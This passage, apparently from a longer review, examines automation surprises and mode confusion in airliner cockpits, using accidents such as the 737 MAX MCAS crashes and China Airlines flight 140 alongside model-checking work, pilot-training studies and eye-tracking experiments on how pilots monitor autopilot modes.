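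A left-side sensor was giving a false angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air, and a stall warning began as the aircraft took off. MCAS did nothing at first because it worked only with the flaps up. When the crew retracted the flaps, a normal step after takeoff, they unknowingly armed MCAS, and it began pushing the nose down. The captain extended the flaps again, and leaving them down would have kept MCAS off, but the crew soon raised them, apparently without discussing it. The captain countered each push with a thumb switch on his control column. After 21 activations he handed control to the first officer, who did not use the switch enough, and the aircraft dived into the sea.

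Pilots could also stop a stabilizer that moved by itself by pulling the column the opposite way. This worked when the autopilot was moving the stabilizer, but not when MCAS was, because MCAS disabled the cutoff that the pull normally triggered. The pilots could not know which result to expect. Barshi and colleagues classify this as a mode error, though it is an unusual one because the crew could not have identified a mode they did not know about. Describing MCAS in the manual would have helped, but perhaps not enough. The crew of the second 737 MAX to crash, in Ethiopia in March 2019, had supposedly learned about MCAS and how to disable it.

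### Another hand on the controls, and a protection limit

Rosenkrans (2008), in *Autoflight Audit*, quotes a DC-9 captain whose first officer knocked the autopilot out of altitude hold while cleaning the controls with a wet wipe at 34,000 feet. Light turbulence hid the slow climb that followed, and neither pilot noticed until an alert sounded at 34,250 feet. In another report, the wake of an aircraft ahead changed a 737's steering mode during a turn, and the crew ended up about 70 degrees off course. Neither incident caused damage.

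An accidental touch had much worse results at Nagoya, Japan, on April 26, 1994. The first officer of China Airlines flight 140 was flying an Airbus A300 toward the runway by hand when he inadvertently activated the go lever. This engaged go-around mode, which is used to abandon a landing and climb away. Thrust increased and the aircraft rose above its descent path. The displays showed the new mode, but nothing the pilots did afterwards suggests that they understood it was engaged.

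They then engaged the autopilot, which was still in go-around mode. According to the *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (1996) by Japan's Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission, the first officer kept pushing the control wheel forward on the captain's instructions to bring the nose down. The wheel moved the elevators, hinged panels on the back of the stabilizer. The autopilot responded by tilting the whole stabilizer the other way, until it was fully nose-up.

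The aviation journalist David Learmount explained why the pilots' pushing did not disconnect the autopilot. In every other mode, pushing that hard would have done so. European certification rules made an exception for go-arounds, because crews might need one near the ground during an automatic landing in fog, and regulators wanted pilots to be able to interrupt it only by deliberately switching the autopilot off. The US Federal Aviation Administration had approved other aircraft in which force alone was enough to disconnect the autopilot. The European authorities dropped their rule in March 1996 because of this accident.

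The pilots eventually disconnected the autopilot, but they left the stabilizer nose-up, and the elevators could not overcome it. As the aircraft approached a stall, a protection called alpha floor increased thrust automatically. The extra thrust, which an aircraft in that state usually needs, pushed the nose up further. The nose rose to 52 degrees, the aircraft lost speed and stalled, and it hit the ground tail first. Seven of the 271 people on board survived, according to the NTSB (1994). FlightGlobal reported that the Japanese commission criticized both the design of the flight-control system and the airline's training.

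Those criticisms don't really conflict. The crew needed to recognize one mode and leave it, and better training might have taught them to do so. But they also had to know that pushing on the wheel, which worked in every other mode, would make things worse in this one.

### Searching for surprises by computer

Investigators found each of these traps after someone had fallen into it. In principle, a computer can find such traps beforehand by model checking, which automates Degani and Heymann's comparison of the machine with the operator's mental model. If the program reaches a state that breaks one of the analyst's rules, it prints the events that led to that state.

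Rushby used this method on the MD-88 surprise. He described the autopilot with two variables, its pitch mode *m* and whether altitude capture is armed, *A*. A third variable, *B*, records whether the pilot expects the climb to stop at the selected altitude. The real aircraft will stop there if capture is armed or if the autopilot is already leveling off, so the pilot is right as long as

*B* = (*A* or *m* = leveling off).

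Rushby's imagined pilot has a simple and sensible mental model in which arming the capture sets a limit on the climb, and the limit stays until the aircraft reaches it or the pilot cancels it. The program took 0.24 seconds to find a sequence of events that breaks this rule.

| Event | Pitch mode (*m*) | Capture armed (*A*) | Pilot expects the climb to stop (*B*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Vertical speed | No | No |
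| Pilot arms altitude capture | Vertical speed | Yes | Yes |
| Aircraft nears the altitude | Leveling off | No | Yes |
| Pilot selects vertical speed | Vertical speed | No | Yes |

The rule still holds in the third row, because the autopilot is leveling off. It fails in the fourth row, where the pilot expects a limit that no longer exists, as Palmer's captain did.

Palmer and the computer scientist Nancy Leveson had already found the flaw by reading through a formal description of the autopilot and looking for indirect transitions. They suggested keeping the capture armed until the aircraft reached its altitude. When Rushby made that change in his model, the program found a second surprise, in which a pilot who pressed altitude hold partway up would unexpectedly disarm the capture. He fixed this, and the program found a third. If the pilot pressed the capture button again while the aircraft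 was leveling off, the capture would disarm but the aircraft would still level off. Rushby made the button do nothing at that stage, and the search ended after seven states with no mismatch.

He also modeled a forgetful pilot by adding an event that randomly reverses the pilot's belief. This produced many errors, which disappeared when he added a light showing whether capture was armed, had the pilot check it before every action, and required the pilot's belief to be correct only after each action. The result supports having such a light, although it depends on the optimistic assumption that the pilot always checks it.

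### What a clean result proves

A search that finishes without finding a mismatch proves that no sequence of the listed events, however long, can make the two descriptions disagree. Simulator trials cannot prove this, because even 22 crews try only a small fraction of the possible sequences. But the proof applies only to the descriptions, and Rushby said he had no idea whether his matched the real MD-88. He presented the method more as a way to find faults than to show that there are none.

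Analysts can safely leave out some details of the machine. Rushby's model allows impossible sequences, such as reaching an altitude before getting near it. This may cause false alarms, but if the looser model contains no mismatch of this kind, a stricter one won't either. Leaving out an event is more dangerous. A model of the 737 in which the altimeter is always right would never put the autothrottle into landing mode at 2,000 feet, so the search would miss the Turkish accident.

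The pilot's mental model is harder to get right because nobody can inspect it directly. Rushby proposed basing it on training materials or the judgment of human-factors specialists. His clean seven-state result depends on the generous assumption that the pilot knows the capture button does nothing during leveling off, because he made that change in the pilot's model as well as the autopilot's. A pilot who didn't know this would press the button, believe the capture was off, and be surprised when the aircraft leveled off.

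The same problem would have arisen with the 777. If an analyst had checked its autothrottle before 2013 using a model of a pilot who understood HOLD, the logic that surprised the Asiana crew could have passed. If the modeled pilot had instead believed that the autothrottle is always working, the logic would have failed the check as soon as that pilot disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers to idle. Interviews with Asiana's pilots could have revealed that belief. For the 737's altimeters, the manuals would have been enough, since the crew probably didn't know what the manuals left out.

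Some checks for mode confusion don't require assumptions about what the operator believes. In *Finding Safety-Critical Causes of Mode Confusion Using Model Checking*, Byrnes and Sturton (2019) looked for places where a system does not adequately show the driver its internal state, and found 52 transitions that broke at least one of their rules. This kind of check can show that the driver lacks information, but not whether the driver would have expected something else.

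Model checking also misses lapses of recall and attention, as Rushby acknowledged. Gelman, Feigh and Rushby (2013) later described combining it with simulation in *Example of a Complementary Use of Model Checking and Agent-Based Simulation*. Simulation can include the speeds and timing that a small model leaves out. In Palmer's case, if the captain had turned the wheel a second earlier, the capture would still have been armed, and the aircraft should have leveled off at 5,000 feet.

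## How operators learn what a system does

Pilots build their beliefs about an autopilot from manuals, courses, simulator sessions and ordinary flights. These beliefs stay incomplete even though the autopilot follows fixed rules. Rushby had to guess what pilots believe before he could check an autopilot for behavior that would surprise them.

In *Explaining Sarter & Woods’ Classical Results*, Javaux (1998) listed every rule for entering or leaving four modes of a Boeing 737 autopilot. He started with the operations manual, but found that it was sometimes incomplete, inconsistent or wrong, and that the information on a single mode was spread over several sections. To finish the list he also needed the maintenance training manual, interviews with instructors and an engineer, and simulator sessions. The four modes had 44 rules in total. Javaux estimated that the whole autopilot had more than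 100, and possibly more than 200.

Sarter and Woods observed ten crews of experienced pilots in 15 simulator sessions as they learned to fly the 737-300, and found that the course taught "recipes" for particular tasks. In the early sessions, the crews mastered basics such as entering data and finding the right page in the flight computer. Their later mistakes and questions were about how the parts of the system worked together. A pilot might correctly describe what the autothrottle does during a normal takeoff but be unable to work out what it would do if the crew abandoned the takeoff. Psychologists call this inert knowledge, meaning facts that a person can recite but fails to use when they matter. Most crews paired a pilot who had flown a highly automated aircraft with one who had not, and the newcomers sometimes held back questions because they felt they were slowing the session down.

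### What 737 pilots knew

To find out what happened after training, Sarter and Woods sent a questionnaire to 887 pilots who flew the 737-300 for one airline. Of the 135 who replied, 45% agreed that the flight management system still had modes and features they did not understand. Agreement was 54% among pilots new to highly automated aircraft and 11% among the 19 who had flown one before. These percentages are rough because few pilots replied, and those who had been surprised by the system may have been more likely to answer.

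In 38 reports, pilots described being unable to follow how the computer planned or flew a descent. One crew had planned to cruise at 31,000 feet, but a controller told them to level off at 29,000, and they did not change the cruise altitude in the computer. The aircraft stayed level past the point where it should have begun to descend. Its speed had fallen from 280 to 190 knots by the time they started down, and the computer then flew the aircraft down at 6,000 feet per minute to get back to the planned path.

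Another 28 reports described uncommanded mode changes, and 54 were about entering data. Many of the data-entry problems arose because three slightly different versions of the software were in service, so a pilot could learn the correct procedure on one aircraft and find that the software on the next rejected it.

Sarter and Woods then used these reports to design a test. Twenty pilots each flew an hour-long trip from Los Angeles to San Francisco in a training simulator, while an instructor and an observer gave them tasks and asked what the system would do. Fourteen of the pilots averaged about 1,000 hours in highly automated aircraft, and the other six were just finishing the course.

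Fewer than six of the 20 pilots had trouble with any of the routine tasks, such as changing the route or setting up a holding pattern. They did much worse in unusual situations. Asked how they would abandon a takeoff at 40 knots, 16 said they would pull back the thrust levers, reverse the engines and brake. This is correct only above 64 knots. At lower speeds the autothrottle is still moving the levers toward takeoff thrust and will push them forward again if the pilot lets go, so the pilot has to disconnect it first. Three of the 16 realized their mistake when the experimenters asked about the autothrottle directly. Javaux pointed out that pilots usually practice abandoned takeoffs at high speed, where they can safely skip this step.

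The pilots also had to say how they would leave approach mode, which follows a radio beam down to the runway, if a controller suddenly told them to turn away. Three pilots knew all three ways to leave the mode once the aircraft was on the beam, and seven did not know any. Several others suggested methods that would have failed, such as pressing the approach button again.

Experience helped with two tasks that come up often on ordinary flights. All 14 experienced pilots could program a small descent during cruise, but five of the six new pilots could not. Five of the new pilots also forgot, at least once, to activate a mode after entering its targets, compared with two of the experienced ones. A pilot who makes this mistake can see that the aircraft is not responding. An abandoned takeoff at 40 knots is rare, so a pilot may go a whole career without finding out that the usual method would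 fail. One participant said afterwards that they had been unaware of this gap in their knowledge.

Sarter and Woods later studied the Airbus A320, a more advanced aircraft whose automation had more authority to act on its own. They collected reports of surprises from its pilots and then watched pilots fly a full simulated mission. Mode errors and surprises still occurred, and Javaux cited the A320 findings as evidence that the problem was not limited to Boeing or the 737.

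### How pilots simplify the rules

Javaux proposed two processes to explain which rules pilots get wrong. In one, frequential simplification, a condition drops out of a remembered rule because it is almost always true when the pilot uses the rule. For example, pressing the altitude hold button on a 737 makes the aircraft level off unless it is already following the beam down to a runway. Pilots use the button several times on a normal flight, nearly always before they reach the beam, and come to remember only that pressing it levels the aircraft. Javaux described pilots on final approach pressing it repeatedly with no effect.

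In inferential simplification, a pilot notices that several modes behave alike, remembers one rule for all of them, and applies it to a mode that behaves differently. Remembering one rule is a sensible way to save memory. On the 737, for example, enough force on the control column overrides any of the four modes Javaux studied, so a pilot needs to learn only one rule. But at Nagoya, a similar generalization about pushing on the A300's control wheel would have failed in go-around mode.

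Both processes can affect the same rule. Suppose a 737 crew abandons a landing with both autopilots engaged, and the aircraft climbs away in go-around mode. It will level off at the altitude the crew has selected only if three conditions are true:

- The aircraft is approaching the selected altitude.
- That altitude was more than 1,000 feet above the aircraft when the go-around began.
- The stabilizer is in a position suitable for flying with one autopilot.

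The second condition is true at most airports because the final altitude for a go-around is usually high enough, and the third is true in most go-arounds. Some pilots therefore remember only the first.

| Approaching the selected altitude? | More than 1,000 feet to climb at the start? | Stabilizer position suitable? | What the autopilot does | What the pilot expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | Yes or no | Yes or no | Keeps climbing | Keeps climbing |
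| Yes | Yes | Yes | Levels off | Levels off |
| Yes | No | Yes or no | Keeps climbing | Levels off |
| Yes | Yes | No | Keeps climbing | Levels off |

For example, if the crew has selected 2,000 feet and begins the go-around at 1,300, the aircraft starts only 700 feet below the selected altitude. It will climb straight through 2,000 feet, possibly toward other traffic, and a pilot who is sure it will level off has little reason to check.

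Some invented numbers show how long the mistake can last. Javaux put the frequency of the second and third conditions only at "close to one", so suppose each is true in 98% of go-arounds, independently of the other. The pilot's shortened rule is then correct in

0.98 × 0.98 ≈ 96%

of cases. The chance that it works in ten go-arounds in a row is about 0.96¹⁰, or roughly two in three. Go-arounds are rare, so ten of them could take many years, and most pilots would reach the end of those years with a false rule and no evidence against it.

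A pilot who has never learned the go-around rule can make the same mistake by generalizing from other modes. In takeoff mode and two of the other climbing modes, the autopilot levels off when it nears the selected altitude, whether or not the two extra conditions are met. Go-around mode closely resembles takeoff mode, so it is natural to assume that it ends the same way.

This account fits what Sarter and Woods found, but the fit is weak support because Javaux designed the account to explain their results. Stronger evidence is that he predicted some gaps nobody had reported, and instructors at Sabena, the Belgian airline where he did the research, then confirmed them. He called his results preliminary. He estimated how often each condition was true from interviews with instructors, some of whom rarely flew passengers. It is also hard to tell whether a pilot has forgotten a condition or never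 learned it, and given the state of the manual, some of the gaps are probably conditions that pilots never learned.

The idea also helps explain a surprise that A320 crews met several times in airline service, described in *Models and Mechanized Methods that Integrate Human Factors into Automation Design* (Crow, Javaux and Rushby, 2000). An air traffic controller holds the aircraft level during its approach, which leaves it too high. The crew selects a steep descent in vertical speed mode and, as Airbus recommended, sets the altitude window to the altitude they would climb to if they had to abandon the landing. That altitude is now above them. If they extend the flaps while the aircraft is still too fast for the flaps, the A320's speed protection switches the autopilot to a mode that flies toward the selected altitude, so the aircraft starts to climb when the crew needs it to descend.

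Most pilots will never see this speed protection operate, so Crow and colleagues assumed that pilots' mental models would not include it. When they gave a model checker a simulated pilot with such a mental model, it found the sequence that had surprised the real crews. Airbus removed the mode change in a later version, so the autopilot stays in vertical speed mode and the aircraft descends less steeply.

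### Do flight hours fill the gaps?

If pilots forget only the rules they seldom need, long experience should at least expose them to more of the exceptions. Mauro, Loukopoulou and Trippe tested whether experienced pilots understand more in *Understanding Pilots' Explanations of Automation Surprises*. They gave 202 airline pilots questionnaires describing surprises in which the automation was working properly, and 178 of the questionnaires were usable. Each pilot had to explain three of five scenarios. An answer passed if it named an accurate cause, even if it did not say how that cause produced the behavior.

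| What happens in the scenario | Pilots who gave only acceptable explanations |
|---|---|
| After a sharp turn, the aircraft flies through the radio beam that leads to the runway | 83% |
| The crew selects a new altitude as the aircraft begins to level off, and it keeps climbing | 49% |
| The pilot selects a turn just after takeoff, and the aircraft flies straight ahead | 48% |
| The crew enters a new runway, and the aircraft does not join the approach to it | 29% |
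| The crew programs a descent, and the aircraft misses the required altitudes | 21% |

The study's abstract gives the range as 19% to 86%, but those figures match the numbers of pilots in its results, not the percentages.

Mauro and colleagues explained the ranking by how far each scenario was from flying by hand. A pilot who steers toward the runway beam too fast and at too sharp an angle will overshoot it, just as the autopilot does, so the problem is familiar. Nothing in manual flying corresponds to an autopilot that doesn't respond to a new altitude because it has already begun to level off. The last two scenarios depend on calculations and stored data inside the flight computer that the crew cannot easily see. After a change of runway, for example, the computer may be left with a gap in the route and hold the last heading. This doesn't happen if the crew changes the runway before a point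 that both approaches share.

Pilots' rank, years of flying and flight hours did not predict how well they did. The captains had flown about 10,900 hours on average and the first officers about 2,400, so a large benefit from experience should have been visible. Pilots with more hours in automated aircraft did slightly worse, though the difference could easily have been due to chance. It also did not matter whether pilots had learned mainly from courses, colleagues or their own flying.

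Captains rated the flight management system as more predictable and more understandable than first officers did, but explained its behavior no better. Airlines, and organizations that run other complex systems, often treat seniority as a sign that someone understands the equipment. Pairing a new pilot with an experienced one may not be enough to fill the gaps in the new pilot's knowledge, because the experienced pilot may have the same gaps and be less aware of them. Confidence was still somewhat informative, since across the whole sample the pilots who found the system more predictable tended to give better explanations.

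The study is limited because some scenarios did not apply to the aircraft a pilot was flying at the time, and because explaining a surprise on paper is different from predicting one in the air. Its finding also seems to conflict with the simulator study, in which experienced pilots did better on several tasks, but that study compared them with people who had no service experience in such aircraft, and the experienced pilots' advantage was mostly in everyday operations. Pilots probably learn a good deal in their first year or so and much less afterwards, because by then they can do everything a normal flight requires.

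Pilots also work around the functions they don't understand. Sarter and Woods found that they kept to a small set of familiar methods, and when things became complicated they stopped programming the flight computer and set simple targets on the panel instead. This is usually good airmanship, but it gives them few chances to learn the functions they avoid.

### Teaching the logic

Mumaw (2000), in *What's it doing now?*, a talk on Boeing's research, similarly said that pilot training covered how to operate the automation but not why it behaved as it did or when to use each mode. Mumaw thought airline service was a poor place to learn the rest, because the displays gave too little feedback, there was no teacher, and the logic was so complicated that it could look inconsistent.

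Pilots partly work out for themselves when to use each mode. In the simulator study, 13 of the 14 experienced pilots chose a quick method for joining a route shortly after takeoff, when they had little time to look down at a keyboard. At 29,000 feet, where they had more time, 11 of them programmed the flight computer. Most of the new pilots did the opposite in both cases. It is harder to learn why a mode works, because a pilot can use it successfully for years without knowing.

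Boeing's remedy was to give airlines material to help pilots build a "simple but complete" mental model of the 757 and 767, concentrating on climbs and descents. A pilot would begin with a task, such as starting a descent early, and read about the choices and likely traps. The pilot would then read about the modes involved, including why each existed, and then about general principles of the system. Mumaw said Boeing planned to test whether this improved pilots' performance.

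Many years later, the Flight Safety Foundation made the same complaint. In a 2014 guide quoted in Air Facts' *On automation and airmanship* (2020), it said that many pilots understood the modes poorly, partly because training emphasized "button pushing" over accurate mental models. In 2015, Trippe and Mauro wrote that new training methods still had to be developed and tested. These authors make a good case that pilots lack an understanding of the logic, but they don't show that a course can teach it. None of them reports a trial comparing pilots who took such a course with pilots who did not.

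Mauro and colleagues wanted pilots to know what each mode controls, where it gets its information, what its target is, and what it will do when it reaches or misses that target. That knowledge would have corrected the Asiana captain's belief about HOLD. It would probably also have corrected the Turkish crew's belief about their altimeters, though they would have needed a better manual too.

Pilots do not need to know every rule, and Javaux tried to find out for Airbus how much pilots could safely do without. Seven instructors and test pilots considered 268 ways the A340's autopilot could change mode, and rated from 1 to 4 how important it was for a pilot to know each condition. A condition stayed in the minimal model if its average rating was above 2.5. To engage both autopilots, for example, pilots needed to know the permitted range of airspeed but not the limits on pitch and bank. According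 to Crow and colleagues, the experts agreed about some mode changes and differed widely about others. They had judged importance by recalling past incidents, and they missed the combination that made the A320 climb. Crow and colleagues suggested running the minimal model through a model checker to see whether the omitted conditions could lead to a dangerous surprise.

Even well-chosen facts may become inert knowledge, which people have but don't recall when they need it. Some of the pilots in the simulator knew how the autothrottle behaved during takeoff but did not think of it when they had to stop. Sarter and Woods therefore wanted pilots to practice moving between modes in realistic and unusual situations, and to continue this practice after qualifying, with a chance to follow up surprises from their own flights. Trippe and Mauro added that even a correct mental model is only a framework,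 which the pilot has to keep filling in with current information about the aircraft. For example, a pilot who knows that an autothrottle can stop controlling speed still has to notice when it does.

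## Noticing a surprise and recovering from it

A false belief about a mode does no harm if the pilot corrects it in time. For that to happen, something in the cockpit has to contradict the belief, and the pilot has to look at it, understand what it means, and act while the aircraft can still recover.

In Degani's cruise control example, the failure came at the start of this sequence because the car had no indicator for him to read. Airliners display the names of their modes, so cockpit failures tend to come later in the sequence. The Flight Safety Foundation (2008) quotes a Boeing 757 captain who was checking the route in the flight computer while the first officer began a descent in flight level change mode, which did not account for the altitude limits further along the approach. The aircraft was down to about 9,400 feet just before a point it had to cross at 10,000 feet or higher.

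### An experiment with false mode displays

In an experiment published in 2007, Nadine Sarter, Randall Mumaw and Christopher Wickens tested how well pilots monitor the autoflight modes. Ten captains and ten first officers from two US airlines each flew a Boeing 747-400 simulator from San Francisco to Los Angeles for about an hour, with an experimenter acting as the second pilot. An eye tracker recorded where each participant looked, and afterwards the participants took a test on how the automation worked.

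The flight included ordinary disruptions. A controller changed the runway, altered an altitude limit, turned the aircraft off its planned route and later changed its cruising altitude. After most of these changes, the pilot had to get the autopilot to follow the flight computer's plan again.

Three times during the flight, the researchers also made the mode display show the wrong mode for that part of the flight and left it there for several minutes. *Analysis of Pilot Monitoring Skills and a Review of Training Effectiveness* (Mumaw, Billman and Feary, 2020) gives the results.

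| False display | Pilots recorded looking at it, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| First (autopilot pitch mode) | 11 |
| Second (autopilot pitch mode) | 10 |
| Third (autothrottle mode) | 10 |

The pilot called out the mode as wrong in only one of these 31 cases. Some of the others may have noticed and kept quiet, especially as the aircraft was still flying normally. But pilots who believe the mode display should be troubled when it shows the wrong mode, and these pilots had several minutes to say so.

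The researchers also checked whether pilots looked at genuine mode changes. The 747-400 draws a green box around a new mode for ten seconds to attract attention. Even so, the eye tracker recorded no look within 20 seconds for 34% of the modes that pilots had selected themselves, 31% of the automatic changes they could expect, and 40% of the less expected ones. Pilots were therefore least likely to look at the changes that most needed checking, though the differences are modest.

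A 2006 experiment by Björklund and colleagues suggests that having an experimenter in the second seat did not make these pilots less careful than a normal crew. Six two-pilot crews each flew a Boeing 737 simulator from Amsterdam to London twice. Mumaw and colleagues report 521 mode changes in the 12 flights, with usable eye-tracking data for 418. In 40% of those 418, there was again no look at the display within 20 seconds.

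The airline's procedure was to look at each new mode and then call it out, so that both pilots knew about it. In 114 of the crews' 146 callouts, the pilot spoke before looking. These pilots were probably announcing the mode they expected, although the procedure is meant to catch wrong expectations.

In two other studies that Mumaw and colleagues reviewed, the monitoring pilot did little to cover the instruments the flying pilot was neglecting. In one, when the crew engaged the autopilot, both pilots shifted their attention from the attitude indicator, which shows pitch and bank, to the navigation display.

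### Why a look is not enough

In the 747-400 experiment, the researchers also created a mode problem by getting the autopilot into VNAV ALT during the cruise. In this mode, the aircraft holds its altitude and does not start down at the planned point. To descend automatically, it had to be in VNAV PTH, and only four of the 20 pilots made sure it was in that mode in time. Nine others looked at the VNAV ALT label during the cruise and did nothing. The remaining seven either did not look at it or had gaps in their eye-tracking data.

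Mumaw and Billman, in *Limitations on the Use of Eye-Tracking Data to Understand Operator Awareness*, offer two explanations for the nine pilots. The pilots may have seen "VNAV" without registering the letters after it, or read the whole label without knowing what it meant for the descent. Many of the pilots whose aircraft failed to descend were surprised and did not understand why. Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens concluded from all their data, including the knowledge test, that uninformative displays and gaps in pilots' knowledge both contributed.

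An eye tracker can't separate these explanations, because it records only where the eyes point. A pilot may be looking at an instrument while thinking about a vacation or trying to follow a complicated radio message. Pilots can also pick up movement at the edge of their vision, such as a rapidly changing airspeed, without looking directly at it. The tracker would count this as a miss, so some of the 31% to 40% may have known more about the mode than their eye movements indicate. But peripheral vision probably helps little with a mode label, because the label is only a few small letters.

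People can also look straight at something and fail to see it. Mumaw and Billman cite an experiment in which nearly half the viewers who were following the action in a video did not notice a person in a gorilla suit walk through it. In the Spanair flight 5022 accident, they write, a visual check of the flaps before takeoff did not catch the wrong setting. Disoriented pilots have flown into the ground while a loud automatic voice repeated "terrain", in some cases for as long as ten seconds.

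Researchers can get closer to what a pilot understands by combining several measures, such as asking pilots to talk through what they are doing, or briefly hiding the display and asking what it showed. In *Thoughts in Flight*, 18 airline pilots flew a 747-400 simulator and reported, when asked, whether they were thinking about the task at hand, the flight more generally, or something unrelated. Such questions may make pilots more attentive. Mumaw and Billman consider the pilot's actions the best evidence. A pilot who changes VNAV ALT to VNAV PTH before the descent has almost certainly seen the label and understood it.

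To see that a display is wrong, a pilot needs an idea of what it should show. Mumaw and colleagues, who interviewed ten very experienced pilots about how they monitor difficult situations, give the example of setting the altimeter. A pilot has to enter the local air pressure before landing. If the correct figure is 29.22 inches of mercury and the pilot enters 30.22, the aircraft will be about 1,000 feet lower than the altimeter indicates. The pilot can't tell this from the altimeter alone, but one who has followed the weather reports and written down a likely pressure can see at once that 30.22 is too high.

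The *Report of the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation WG* (2013), which regulators, companies and researchers prepared for the US Federal Aviation Administration, includes findings from observers who rode in the cockpit on ordinary airline flights. Some crews called out and cross-checked their modes correctly and still became confused. The crews that avoided confusion had worked out and discussed beforehand what each mode would do, in more depth than their procedures required.

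The evidence is mixed on whether pilots do better when they look at the important instruments more often. In one study of 12 crews who had to abandon a landing unexpectedly, the monitoring pilots in the six best-performing crews spent 19% of their time looking at airspeed, compared with less than 12% in the others. But where a pilot should look evidently depends on what the aircraft is doing. More time spent looking at the attitude indicator was associated with better flying in a study of manual approaches, but with worse decisions in a study of autopilot approaches.

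### From noticing to recovery

Automation can also make a problem harder to notice early, because an autopilot corrects for small disturbances that a pilot flying by hand would feel through the controls. In *Pilot problem detection during manual and automated flight*, Van den Eijkel, Landman and colleagues gave 20 airline pilots a gradual engine failure or ice buildup in a simulator, once while flying by hand and once on autopilot. The pilots detected the ice slightly sooner when flying by hand, but the difference was only borderline statistically significant.

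Once pilots notice a surprise, they have to find out what is happening. In a 2015 experiment, the automation unexpectedly kept the aircraft from its intended path. Pilots who noticed switched from long looks at a few instruments to quick glances at many. This is a sensible way to search for an explanation, but the aircraft keeps moving in the meantime. The MD-88 captain in Palmer's study was climbing at about 4,000 feet per minute, so a delay of seven or eight seconds was enough to take the aircraft 500 feet too high.

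Crews in the cruise usually have much longer, and certainly longer than air-defense crews tend to have. Mumaw and colleagues describe an arrival at San Francisco in which an aircraft at 31,000 feet must be at or below 16,000 by a certain point. Pilots use a rule of thumb of three nautical miles for every 1,000 feet of descent, so they need

15 × 3 = 45 nautical miles.

Suppose VNAV ALT keeps the aircraft level past that point at a ground speed of 450 knots (7.5 miles per minute). A crew that notices after one minute has 37.5 miles left and must descend 400 feet per mile instead of about 330, which is easy enough with the speedbrakes, panels on the wings that add drag. After three minutes, only 22.5 miles remain and the descent must be twice as steep as planned, so the crew will probably have to tell the controller that they can't make the restriction. How serious the consequences of the same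 false belief are therefore depends on when the crew discovers it.

Pilots often recover by switching to a simpler mode or flying by hand. The observers on airline flights regularly saw crews do this successfully when the flight computer could not meet a controller's request. But a simpler mode helps only if the pilot knows what the rest of the automation is doing. At San Francisco, the Asiana captain disconnected the autopilot, which left no system controlling the speed. At Nagoya, the crew disconnected the autopilot but left the stabilizer where the autopilot had put it.

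A safety team that examined 50 incidents in detail also found that, in almost every case, the crew did not understand what the automation was doing or did not know how to correct it. Changing to another level of automation often made things worse, and in all 50 incidents the crew failed to get back to the intended path in time. Because the team examined cases that had gone wrong, its findings provide little evidence of how often changing levels fails. They do suggest that crews in trouble need to know which functions remain active after they switch.

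### How often surprises happen and how they end

In *Automation surprise*, De Boer and Hurts (2017) surveyed 200 Dutch airline pilots and estimated that each had about three surprises a year. Fewer than 10% of the surprises they reviewed put the aircraft in an undesired state, and one damaged an aircraft. At three surprises a year, a 10% rate would mean one undesired state per pilot about every three years. De Boer and Hurts estimated that events serious enough to report occur once every one to three years.

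The median pilot in the survey flew 28 flights a month, or 336 a year, so a surprise occurred about once in 110 flights. Surprises were more common among pilots with less experience, in more complex modes, and during duty periods longer than eight hours. The effect of experience is a little puzzling, because Mauro and colleagues found that experienced pilots were no better at explaining the automation. They may have seen most of its common quirks before and stopped being surprised by them.

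The survey counted only mismatches that pilots discovered and remembered. In the Amsterdam to London experiment, no pilot was recorded looking in time at 40% of the 418 mode changes, which is about 167 changes, or 14 per flight. At that rate, a pilot would fail to check more than 1,500 mode changes for every surprise reported in the survey. The comparison is rough because it combines a simulator experiment with pilots' memories of real flights. Still, it shows that most unchecked mode changes don't lead to a surprise, usually because the aircraft does what the pilot expected.

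Incident databases have the opposite problem, because they mostly contain surprises that had consequences. Trippe and Mauro found 234 surprises in the US reports they reviewed from 2012. At three surprises each per year, the 200 Dutch pilots alone would have had about 600. Pilots have little reason to report a surprise they corrected in two seconds, and are more likely to file a report after leaving their assigned altitude.

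Accident investigations select even more strongly for bad outcomes. Investigators cited mode selection errors in 27% of the accidents that the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group reviewed. In its analysis of observed flights, the group attributed more than 40% of the poor or marginal ratings for use of automation to how pilots used modes. These are shares of accidents and of low ratings, so neither figure gives the chance that a flight will include a mode error.

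| Evidence | What it counts | How it may mislead |
|---|---|---|
| De Boer and Hurts's survey | Surprises that pilots remember | Omits errors they never discovered; pilots with a story to tell may be more likely to answer |
| Trippe and Mauro's incident reports | Surprises that pilots chose to report | Omits most harmless cases, so surprises look more dangerous than they are |
| Accident investigations | Errors that investigators identified afterwards | Omits successful recoveries; agencies differ in what they look for |
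| Observed airline flights | Errors visible to someone in the cockpit | Omits false beliefs that do not affect behavior; crews may be more careful when watched |

The working group complained that very few sources record pilots overcoming a problem. The Dutch survey does include surprises that ended well, and it is the best of these sources for estimating how often that happens. It can't be used to estimate how often pilots are confused, because a confused pilot whose flight goes smoothly has nothing to report.

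### Inattention or a reasonable misunderstanding?

Researchers disagree about whether these failures are lapses of attention. Parasuraman and Manzey's model, which blames over-trust, implies that there is a right amount of checking and that the operator did less. Under this model, the remedy would be to make pilots more resistant to complacency. Under Rankin and colleagues' sense-making model, it would be to give pilots practice with ambiguous and conflicting information and to make automation easier to understand.

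Robert de Boer and Sidney Dekker used answers from the Dutch survey to test the two models in *Models of Automation Surprise*. They derived three differences between them:

- **Trust.** If surprises come from over-trust, a surprise should reduce the pilot's trust considerably.
- **Discovery.** If pilots have stopped checking, an alarm or the other pilot should usually be what alerts them.
- **Cause.** Pilots should blame over-trust and poor awareness under the first model, and lack of knowledge under the second.

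Most pilots reported no loss of trust, and only 17 of 180 rated it in the upper half of the scale. Of the 176 who answered the question about discovery, 89% had noticed the surprise themselves, 7% had learned of it from an alerting system and 5% from the other pilot. Pilots most often attributed the surprise to a "system malfunction", which they named in 63% of cases. De Boer and Dekker concluded that the results fit the sense-making model on all three points.

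The survey supports that conclusion less well than De Boer and Dekker suggest. They asked pilots to recall the last time they had exclaimed something like "What is it doing now?", which people mostly say when they have noticed something themselves. Defenders of the attention model could reply that a complacent pilot will eventually notice once the aircraft does something odd enough. The statistical tests do not help choose between the models, because they show only that pilots did not spread their answers evenly across the options.

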